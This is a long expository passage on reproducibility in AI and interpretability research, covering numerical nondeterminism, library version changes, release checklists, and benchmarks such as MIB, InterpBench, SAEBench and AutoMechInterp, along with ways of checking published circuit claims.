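Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The researchers estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%.

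Nobody reran those papers. The estimate comes from what the papers share, combined with success rates from a much smaller study. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies and had to drop eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven that shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and another 27% had only open data, so the estimate is

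0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 55% + 9% = 64%

The 86% is based on only seven cases, six of them positive, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 97%. "Open code" means only that the paper mentions a link. *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers* (2022) found that 8.1% of the linked repositories were no longer accessible. Coakley and colleagues use "reproducible" to mean that someone else can draw the same conclusions, which is easier than getting the same numbers.

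Sharing untidy code still seems better than sharing none. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* found no link between how well researchers had documented their code and whether the reproduction succeeded, though this result rests on only a few papers.

Even with the code, readers may not know exactly what the researchers ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then scored twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they disclosed the benchmark version, the software around the model, the inference settings, the cost and the types of failure. The mean was 0.38 for eight benchmarks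 of AI agents and 0.66 for four classical benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions.

Leaving out the field for surrounding software, which applies only to the agent papers, would lower the agent mean to 0.36, because that field averages 0.44. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest the opposite, that the field pulls the mean down. One auditor scored all twelve papers in a single pass. The papers don't represent the whole literature, and none of them is an interpretability paper. Every score of zero came from an omission, not a false statement, so the best fix may be for the experiment's code to record its settings at every run.

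### What to release

| Item | What to include | Problem if it's missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every clean and corrupted prompt, exactly as the model receives it | A rerun may use slightly different sentences |
| Configuration | Metric, ablation, cutoff, batch size, padding and precision | Readers have to guess, or rely on defaults that may change |
| Model | Repository, revision and tokeniser | The files under a model's name can change |
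| Packages | The exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies | An update can change the results |
| Seeds | The seeds for sampling prompts, resampling and random circuits | A rerun draws different controls |
| Raw outputs | One row per prompt and run, with both answers' logits | Readers can check only the averages |
| Analysis scripts | Code that rebuilds every table and figure from the raw outputs | Copying errors and unreported exclusions stay hidden |
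| One command | A script that runs every step in order | Manual steps exist only in the researcher's memory |

Researchers can also package the whole software environment as a container. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend identifying it by its digest, a hash of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different container. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest.

The configuration has to specify when an intervention applies as well as where. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, the researchers saved activations from one prompt and patched them in while the model processed another. The model then generated up to 4,096 tokens, and the patching code ran again at each one. The paper therefore specifies that the patch applies only while the model processes the prompt. Someone who knew only which layer to patch could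 easily leave the patch on during generation, which would overwrite the activations of every generated token with the saved ones.

Researchers can use saved raw outputs to answer questions they didn't have when they ran the experiment. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether probes give the same verdicts when the batch size or precision changes. The extraction code didn't record which tokens the models generated, but it saved the logits at several positions. Because the models always chose the token with the highest logit, Khatri could work out those tokens without running the models again.

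### A test that needs no GPU

Most researchers run language models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. A stranger should be able to check the basics without one. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte at full precision, so an ordinary laptop can run this test of an IOI study:

1. Rebuild the tables from the saved outputs. They should match the paper to the last printed digit.
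2. Run ten prompts, one at a time, and compare the logit differences with the saved ones. They should agree to within, say, 0.001.
3. Replace one head's output with itself. Nothing should change.
4. Patch the same head from the clean run into the corrupted one, and compare the effect with the saved value.

The fourth step is necessary because the third would pass even if the patching code never ran. If the study's model is too large for a laptop, the stranger can still rebuild the tables. They can also run the other steps on a small model with the same architecture, using values the researcher saved for that model, although this tests only the code and not the finding.

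### Rounding and batch size

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bf16, a 16-bit format that many models use and in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078.

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first sum, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the result rounds up. In the second, each small number is less than half a step, so it is rounded away when added to 1.

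The order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on how many prompts it processes together. A server groups requests from different users, so the same prompt can get a different answer depending on what else the server is processing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of nondeterminism. The order is not random, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports identical results from multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU. In another test, it reports 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one prompt, but only one with code that adds in the same order at any batch size.

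These differences can affect benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, with the models always choosing the highest-scoring token. In bf16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three questions. In fp32, a 32-bit format, its accuracy was the same in every setup.

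Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of precision on a small Qwen model by comparing prompts run alone with the same prompts in batches of 32. They also ran every prompt alone twice as a control, and the top token never changed between those runs.

| Format | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Changes of top token in 32,640 |
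|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| fp16 | 0.011 | 45 |
| bf16 | 0.084 | 320 |

The fp16 format also uses 16 bits but has three more bits of precision than bf16, so its steps are eight (2³) times smaller. The measured changes were also eight times smaller.

Their results also show how a stability check can mislead. In bf16, switching from single prompts to batches of 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions in 384-token texts but at none in 512-token texts, because at that length the GPU software happened to add numbers in the same order either way. Researchers should therefore check stability at the prompt lengths and batch sizes their study uses.

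### What rounding does to interpretability results

In Khatri's study of 768 probes and three models, changing the batch size or precision changed only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts at the end of the prompt, but 2.8% at the twentieth generated token. Most of the changes at the later position occurred because a rounding difference had led the model to choose another token and continue differently. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it matched. Researchers who study generated text can avoid most of these changes by saving the text and feeding the same tokens to the model in every rerun.

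Some precision problems are much larger. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that running Pythia-70M in bf16 raised its average prediction loss from 4.55 to 6.68. The model's median logit is 1,061, but the median gap between its top two logits is only 0.73. Near 1,061, bf16 numbers are 8 apart, so the format can't represent most of the differences that determine the answer. An IOI study of this model in bf16 would produce largely meaningless logit differences, even if every rerun agreed.

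Gemma-3-4B failed in fp16 because its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold. Most of the values saved from these runs weren't valid numbers, so Khatri excluded them. A release should therefore include a check for invalid numbers and a comparison of a few results with fp32.

### When the library changes the experiment

Interpretability researchers mostly use shared libraries to read and change activations, and a library update can alter an experiment even if the experiment's own code stays the same. For example, versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, one of the most widely used libraries, rebuilt each model in the library's own code and by default adjusted its weights to make them easier to analyse. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a new loading method that wraps the original model and leaves its weights unchanged. The old method still works but will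 probably be removed in the next major version. Researchers who want the old adjustments with the new method have to request them, according to the TransformerLens migration guide.

The adjustments leave the intact model's predictions unchanged, apart from rounding, but they can change what a researcher measures inside it. One adjustment subtracts the average logit from every logit, which changes the logit of "Mary" but not the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

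Another adjustment affects ablation. In GPT-2, an attention head averages vectors from earlier positions, and each vector includes the same constant b. Because the averaging weights aⱼ add up to 1,

head output = Σ aⱼ(vⱼ + b) = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b

The old default moves b out of the head and into a bias for the whole layer, so b stays in the model when a researcher sets the head's output to zero. With the original weights, zeroing the head also removes b. Two researchers can therefore zero-ablate the same head in the same model and get different results. Mean ablation and patching from another prompt avoid this because the replacement includes b whenever the original output did.

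The same hook, a named point where a library reads or changes activations, can read different activations in different models. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains that some hooks read the residual stream before normalisation in most models but after the attention step in others, such as OLMo 2. It also warns against applying the weight adjustments twice, which is easy to do by rerunning a notebook cell.

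Another library, nnsight, works directly on the models in Hugging Face's transformers package, so changes in that package can break experiments. Dumas (2025) reports that in version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers began returning activations directly instead of inside a list-like object. Code that took the first item would still run, but could get the activations for only the first prompt in the batch. According to Dumas, this caused silent errors in many experiments. His own library, nnterp, caught the change on the first day because it checks every model it loads, for example by testing that an intervention affects the output. He describes these checks as basic, so subtler errors could still get through.

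Changed defaults are harder to notice than removed options. Version 6 of SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, removed several old options, and a script that used them would usually fail with an error. The same version also raised two default settings for one type of autoencoder, from 0.001 to 0.05 and from 0.001 to 0.01. A script that relied on those defaults could train a different autoencoder without any warning. Researchers can prevent this by pinning the library version and writing out every setting, including the defaults.

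### Identical, or close enough?

Bit-identical output means that every stored number matches exactly. This is a reasonable requirement when the inputs, software and hardware are the same. For example, Khatri retrained the probes on the same saved activations and reproduced all 7,776 pairs of accuracy scores exactly. A difference in such a test usually comes from a bug or an unset seed.

Exact agreement across batch sizes is also possible, but it slows the model by about a factor of two, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. It doesn't make the numbers more accurate, because the same rounding errors occur every time.

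On different hardware, requiring agreement within a tolerance makes more sense, with the tolerance based on measured variation and fixed before the comparison. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) does this for a test with 225 questions. Repeating a batch gave identical scores. Changing the batch size from one to eight changed five or six answers, but some changes cancelled out, so the total score never moved by more than three questions. The researchers therefore treat differences of up to three questions as noise.

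Individual answers can change even when the overall score stays within its tolerance. In Khatri's study, accuracy at the twentieth generated token moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while 2.8% of the verdicts changed. If a claim concerns particular prompts, the tolerance should apply to those prompts.

The tolerance also has to be small compared with the effect. A tolerance of 0.05 is acceptable for a head that restores 0.25 of the behaviour, but not for one that restores 0.02. For a circuit, researchers should release every edge's score as well as the final list of edges, so readers can see whether an edge that disappeared in a rerun had been close to the cutoff. If a claim passes its threshold by less than the tolerance, researchers should say in the paper that it might fail in a rerun.

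### What a release can't include, or can't fix

Saved activations can be too large to share. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer produces about 1.3 megabytes of residual-stream activations per token in a 16-bit format, or 6.6 terabytes for 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. Researchers can instead share the measurements for every prompt, the code that extracts the activations, and full activations for perhaps ten prompts. Readers can then check the extraction, but they will have to run the model again to answer any new question about the activations.

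Working code can also repeat a mistake. Sheng and Fu's tie-breaking rule, for example, would have given the same misleading overlap on every rerun. Publishing the edge scores and the selection code makes such errors easier to find.

Tests on closed models are the hardest to rerun because outsiders can send prompts to these models but usually can't read or patch their activations. The company can also replace a model without changing its name, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of every run. A laboratory that can't release its weights can still release its prompts, analysis plan, code and per-prompt measurements, along with the model's exact internal version number. It can also run the same analysis on an open model so that outsiders can check the code, but this provides no direct evidence about the closed one.

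A better option is to let outsiders run tests on the laboratory's servers. Researchers can already use nnsight to run experiments on remotely hosted open models. A laboratory could offer something similar for a fixed version of its model, where outsiders choose the prompts and the heads to patch but receive only the logits. Outsiders would still have to trust that the server was running the stated model, but they could test the claim on prompts the laboratory had never seen.

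## Choosing a public benchmark and knowing what it certifies

A result that reproduces exactly may still come from a poor method. Public benchmarks fix the models, prompts and scores, so researchers can't each test their own method on the examples that suit it. Most rank methods, such as ways of finding circuits. A newer kind checks whether the evidence for a particular claim is good enough. Researchers may need both, because a method that ranks first can still return a wrong circuit on a new task.

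### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ICML 2025) ranks methods in two tracks. The circuit track compares methods that find the parts of a model responsible for a task. The causal variable track compares methods that find where a model stores one intermediate value, such as the carried digit in a sum.

Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about cities. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Not every model is tested on every task. For example, GPT-2 small gets 92% of the IOI sentences right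 but only 6% of the colour questions, so the benchmark uses it only for IOI.

An entry in the circuit track goes through these steps:

1. The researcher runs the method on public training prompts. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts for patching.
2. The method gives every edge in the model an importance score.
3. The researcher uploads the scores, or nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges.
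4. The benchmark runs each circuit on private test prompts and replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual prompts.
5. It computes the faithfulness of each circuit and combines the results into two scores.

MIB fixes the counterfactuals because, as with any corrupted prompt, changing them changes what the experiment tests.

### Two scores for circuits of every size

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so comparing two methods at a single size can favour either one. MIB instead measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the two scores are

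CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0, where every circuit behaves exactly like the full model. In practice MIB measures f at ten sizes and joins the points with straight lines. Here is an invented example with four sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
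|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Each term below is the width of an interval times the average height over it:

CPR of A = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85

CPR of B = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25

CMD of A = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15

CMD of B = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55

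B scores better on CPR because its half-size circuit favors the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, but A scores better on CMD. Mueller and colleagues see a use for both, since CPR is for finding the components that help the model do the task, while CMD also gives credit for components that work against the right answer. CMD is the relevant score for a claim about how the model behaves.

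Both scores give little weight to small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand. Half of the area comes from circuits that keep more than 50% of the edges, and less than 1% comes from circuits that keep under 1%. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages faithfulness over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and caps it at 1. In one of the paper's examples, one curve stays at zero for the smallest circuits and later rises above 1, while another rises early. The first curve has the higher CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, but the early curve scores higher on the paper's measure, 0.76 to 0.59.

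### Which circuit methods did best

The best method on average was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which improves the usual gradient estimate by repeating it at several points between the two prompts. The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The last column gives the AUROC for the model with a known circuit, which is the probability that a method scores an edge in the circuit above one outside it.

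| Method | CMD, IOI on GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI on Qwen-2.5 | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also tests one edge at a time, and those results may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Counterfactual ablation mostly beat mean ablation, but it had an advantage because MIB also uses counterfactual ablation to test the circuits.

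*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB, held at that year's workshop. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the edge scores of four methods and raised CPR on GPT-2 small's IOI task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG, but its CMD was no better (0.03 for both). This averaging method had scores for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task. Another team dropped edges whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. This gave some of the best CMD scores but did much worse than EAP-IG on Llama's colour questions (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

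The two scores for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small must come from different circuits. A curve with an average height of 1.85 is on average at least 0.85 away from 1, yet the CMD was 0.03. The evaluation presumably ranked edges by their signed effect for CPR and by the size of the effect for CMD. A method can therefore score well on both without finding one circuit that does. Papers may also calculate the scores differently. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which takes its metrics from MIB, reports CPRs close to 1 for EAP-IG on IOI, while the shared task reports 1.63 to 3.20.

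Some differences between methods are probably noise. The colour task has only 50 questions in each test set. On Llama, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18 in the original paper and 0.09 on the shared task's private questions, which moved it from joint last among the four EAP variants to first.

Later papers have used MIB to test new methods. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes how MIB's strongest attribution methods calculate gradients. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with another 2026 method, Matryoshka Attribution, on 12 combinations of model and task in MIB's public test set. Which method looks better depends on the score. JuntaLearner's 1 − CMD values added up to 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. But Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly through overshoot, and its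 circuits became faithful at smaller sizes.

### Testing a causal variable

In the second track, the researcher starts with a simple program that might describe how the model works, such as adding two numbers by carrying the one. The researcher then claims that certain features inside the model hold one of the program's variables. An interchange intervention tests the claim by changing the variable in the program and the features in the model, then comparing the outputs.

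In the sum 17 + 25, adding 7 + 5 produces a carry. The counterfactual is 30 + 47, which has none. If the carry is set to 0, the program answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry features with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

interchange-intervention accuracy = matching pairs / all pairs

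MIB uses this measure for every task except IOI, where it compares logits. The table gives average accuracies across layers for Gemma-2, in percent. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in activation space, guided by the program's variable. The next two columns show results from learning to select the vector's ordinary dimensions or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
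|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Position of that answer | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carry in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

SAE features did no better overall than ordinary dimensions. In the 16 comparisons on Gemma and Llama, their average was lower 14 times, equal once and one point higher once. Mueller and colleagues note that this fits the results of AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines. But MIB tested only publicly released SAEs, on variables that the researchers had named in advance. People also use SAEs to look for concepts that nobody has thought of, which this track doesn't test.

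Low scores are hard to interpret. The carry results for Gemma are at chance, which could mean that the methods missed the variable or that Gemma doesn't add by carrying.

High scores can mislead as well. One team in this track of the shared task extended DAS with non-linear transformations, which raised the average accuracy for a city's country on Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't contain, because they may learn to compute the variable themselves. A model with random weights would be a useful negative control.

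### Models with a known circuit

MIB can't establish whether a circuit in GPT-2 small is correct, because nobody knows the true circuit. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling known programs into models. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 models that are meant to be more realistic because their weights come from training. The researchers trained each model to respond as its program would when they swapped activations between inputs. They also intervened on components outside the intended circuit, so that the model would learn not to rely on them.

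Such a model makes a good positive control because a researcher can check directly how many true edges a method finds and how many false ones it adds.

It is less clear that success carries over to natural models. Mueller and colleagues point out that the tasks are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Natural models also contain redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and InterpBench's training would tend to remove redundancy of this kind.

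The methods also rank differently on the two kinds of model. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation was poor on GPT-2 small but second-best on the known circuit. The known circuit may be unlike natural ones, or CMD may give good scores to circuits that preserve the behaviour without containing the right edges. One model with a known circuit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

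### SAEBench and its reliability

SAEs have no answer key either, so SAEBench scores them with several indirect measures:

- *Sparse probing* tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few SAE features. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, trained for instance on data where every doctor is a man. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the features linked to gender.
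- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the features linked to one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others.
- *Automated interpretation* has one language model describe a feature and another predict from the description when the feature will be active.
- *RAVEL* tests whether changing some features alters one fact about a city and leaves the others alone.

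In May 2026, one of SAEBench's own developers published an audit of these measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, two SAEs that have each been scored once must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The 2.78 is the usual critical value for an estimate from five runs.

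| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another before a single run could separate them.

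SCR and TPP also failed more basic tests. With 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin then tested the metrics on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, for which a perfect SAE can be constructed. At its usual setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely an SAE's features matched the true ones. Chanin recommends using neither. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to represent.

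Even the better measures often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On many of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed, so results from training each variant only once would mostly reflect chance.

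A score can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Automated interpretation scores were steady in Chanin's reruns, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs fit to a transformer with random weights get similar scores to SAEs fit to a trained one. Chanin also cites work in which SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing. Reports of SAEBench scores should therefore include a random baseline.

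### AutoMechInterp: checking a single claim

None of these rankings shows whether a researcher's own circuit claim is ready to publish. AutoMechInterp, an open-source project, is meant to assess this with a fixed set of rules. The researcher can use any discovery method, then submits a bundle of four files: the protocol with its thresholds, the hypotheses, the intervention results, and a manifest for checking that the files are intact. The claim can be about an attention head, an edge, a neuron, an SAE feature or several other kinds of component.

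The program then applies a series of gates. AutoMechInterp's *The Benchmark Contract* groups them into causal evidence, negative controls, robustness, sensitivity to the method, statistics, and the integrity of the files. Each gate returns "pass", "fail" or "not evaluated", so a missing experiment doesn't look like a failed one. From these results the program assigns one of five tiers, which AutoMechInterp's *Verifier-First Benchmark* links to a decision:

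| Tier | Decision |
|---|---|
| Cross-model confirmed | Ready to share, with evidence that the claim transfers |
| Single-model confirmed | Ready to share as a claim about one model |
| Causal tested, unstable | Hold the claim and test its robustness |
| Suggestive | Treat as exploratory and run a confirmatory test |
| Rejected | Revise before claiming a mechanism |

The same bundle should always get the same tier, so the verdict is reproducible, but it may still be wrong. The project acknowledges that it can't prove that a circuit is the true one. A rejected claim may also be true, since the tier reflects only the evidence submitted. The gates use results that the researcher supplies, so a faulty experiment with satisfactory controls could pass. *The Story is Not the Science* describes a different approach, in which AI agents examine a study's code and data alongside the paper.

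There is little evidence so far that the verifier works. AutoMechInterp's *Understand Real Failure Patterns* gives commands for three stress tests on an IOI bundle from GPT-2 small, including one that attacks the verifier, but no results. AutoMechInterp's *FAQ* says acceptance rates are often low but gives no figure. No outside group appears to have published a study that uses the verifier.

Researchers could test AutoMechInterp by submitting claims with known answers. InterpBench could supply true circuits, and swapping some of their edges would produce false ones. The share of false claims that pass and of true claims that fail would show how reliable the "confirmed" tier is. Until somebody runs this test, AutoMechInterp is more useful as a checklist than as a way to certify claims.

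### How a score can rise without a better explanation

Once a score decides which method is best, researchers have a reason to optimise it directly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. They trained JuntaLearner to find heads whose removal harms the task, while Matryoshka Attribution is trained to find circuits that preserve the task when everything else is removed. Each method did best on the measure closest to its own training.

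Choosing the settings also helped JuntaLearner. The "net" measure subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks from the damage it does to the target task. With one default configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 across 15 combinations of model and task, against 0.47 for exact patching of each head. Picking the highest-scoring configuration for each combination raised JuntaLearner's average to 0.54, so nearly all of its lead came from tuning.

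MIB's private test set limits this kind of tuning. But IOI's private prompts differ from the public ones in their names and objects, and Mueller and colleagues don't mention new sentence templates. A method tuned to the public sentence templates could therefore still do well. Researchers who submit many versions can also learn from the private scores. Limiting submissions and adding new templates each year would make the test harder to overfit.

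A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score without reproducing most of the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that, under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors. In the remaining cases, the circuit picked the right name where the model had picked the wrong one. The model makes so few errors on this task that they barely affect the average.

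Circuits may reproduce errors less often because errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. This explains some of the gap between correct answers and errors on MIB's science questions. A Llama circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but on only 46.7% of correct answers that were equally close calls. For IOI, the gap remained after the same adjustment. Zhang and colleagues then added 63 combinations of head and token position to the IOI circuit. On fresh prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, and lost only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. The original circuit had therefore left out real parts of the mechanism, and its faithfulness score barely reflected the omission.

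Reporting several measures makes such gaps easier to see if the measures can disagree. CPR and CMD both summarise the same faithfulness curve, so adding a test of removal or of errors to one of them is more informative than adding the other.

A more basic limitation is that MIB's tasks are far from the uses people care about most. They have short answers with a clear right choice, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. Someone who wants to know whether a frontier model is deceiving its users learns little from a method's score on colour questions. Small tasks are still a sensible first test because the experiments require few resources and people can check the answers. Mueller and colleagues included ARC partly because it was a more realistic task that interpretability researchers hadn't yet studied.

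Finally, a frozen benchmark keeps its mistakes, just as a frozen prompt set does. The MIB paper, for instance, defines the carry as 1 when two digits add up to more than 10, although 5 + 5 also produces a carry. This may be only a slip in the text. If the code used the same definition, the 9% of digit pairs that add up to exactly 10 would be mislabeled, and methods that found the true carry would lose points.

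The remedy is again a new version, but the maintainers should rescore old entries where they can. SAEBench has added sae-probes since its original release, and AutoMechInterp's *Benchmark Positioning* says each version of its protocol has its own fixed rules. Papers then have to state which version they used.

### Which benchmark for which claim

| Claim | Where to test it | What a good result supports |
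|---|---|---|
| This method finds better circuits | MIB's circuit track, with CMD as the main score, and InterpBench | The method works on these tasks and can recover known circuits |
| These features hold a certain variable | MIB's variable track, including RAVEL | Changing the features has the predicted effect on the tested prompts |
| This type of SAE is better | sae-probes, with several training seeds and a random baseline | A few features are enough to recognise many concepts |
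| This way of steering is better | AxBench | The method beats simple baselines on that benchmark's tasks |
| This circuit does this task in this model | A registered test on held-out prompts, with AutoMechInterp as a checklist | The evidence meets rules fixed in advance |

None of these benchmarks can establish that a mechanism, such as a hidden goal, is absent. They also don't cover mechanisms that unfold over long reasoning or many agent steps, or claims about closed models whose activations outsiders can't read. For claims like these, researchers have to build their own test, using models trained with and without the mechanism as positive and negative controls.

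## Checking someone else's claim

A benchmark can show which method is better, but a reviewer usually has to check one claim in one paper. In *The Story is Not the Science*, experts needed 3.35 hours on average to work through a human-written interpretability project with a checklist, including rerunning its code. Few peer reviewers can spend that long on each paper, so it makes sense to start with checks that take minutes. Their results also help the reviewer decide what the slower checks should test.

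| Check | Rough time | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the wording match the method? | 10 minutes | Check the claim as written | Write a narrower claim and check that |
| Did the plan come first, and does the paper follow it? | 20 minutes | The result tests a prediction | The result is exploratory |
| Does the paper report failures and exclusions? | 20 minutes | The average covers all the planned prompts | Add the missing cases or work out the worst case |
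| Does the code run and give the same numbers? | 1–3 hours | The analysis really produces this number | The number rests on the researchers' word |
| Does the result hold on new prompts? | Half a day | The claim extends to prompts of this kind | The claim covers only the prompts that worked |
| Does it hold under a second defensible analysis? | A day or more | The conclusion doesn't depend on that choice | The claim has to name the choice |

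In an invented example, a paper on an open model with 2 billion parameters claims that "head 11.4 is the mechanism that decides whether the model refuses a harmful request". The researchers used 20 templates to write 400 pairs of prompts, each containing a harmful request and a similar harmless one. They measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" as the first word of the answer. When they patched the head's output from the harmful request into the harmless one, this score moved 70% of the way to its value on the harmful request.

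### Does the wording exceed the method?

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), sorts claims into three levels. Probing supports only the lowest, an association. Patching and steering support the middle level, an average effect over the tested prompts. The highest level is counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different. The paper also puts claims that use words such as "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at this level, because readers may take them to mean that a mechanism is necessary or the only one.

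The researchers then checked how often a claim's wording is stronger than its method supports, using 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human oversight, rated the wording too strong in 99 of the 185 claims with a valid score (53.5%). Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, also rated the claims from a fixed prompt. Their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9%. Agreement about the strength of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was below the 0.6 target the researchers had set in advance.

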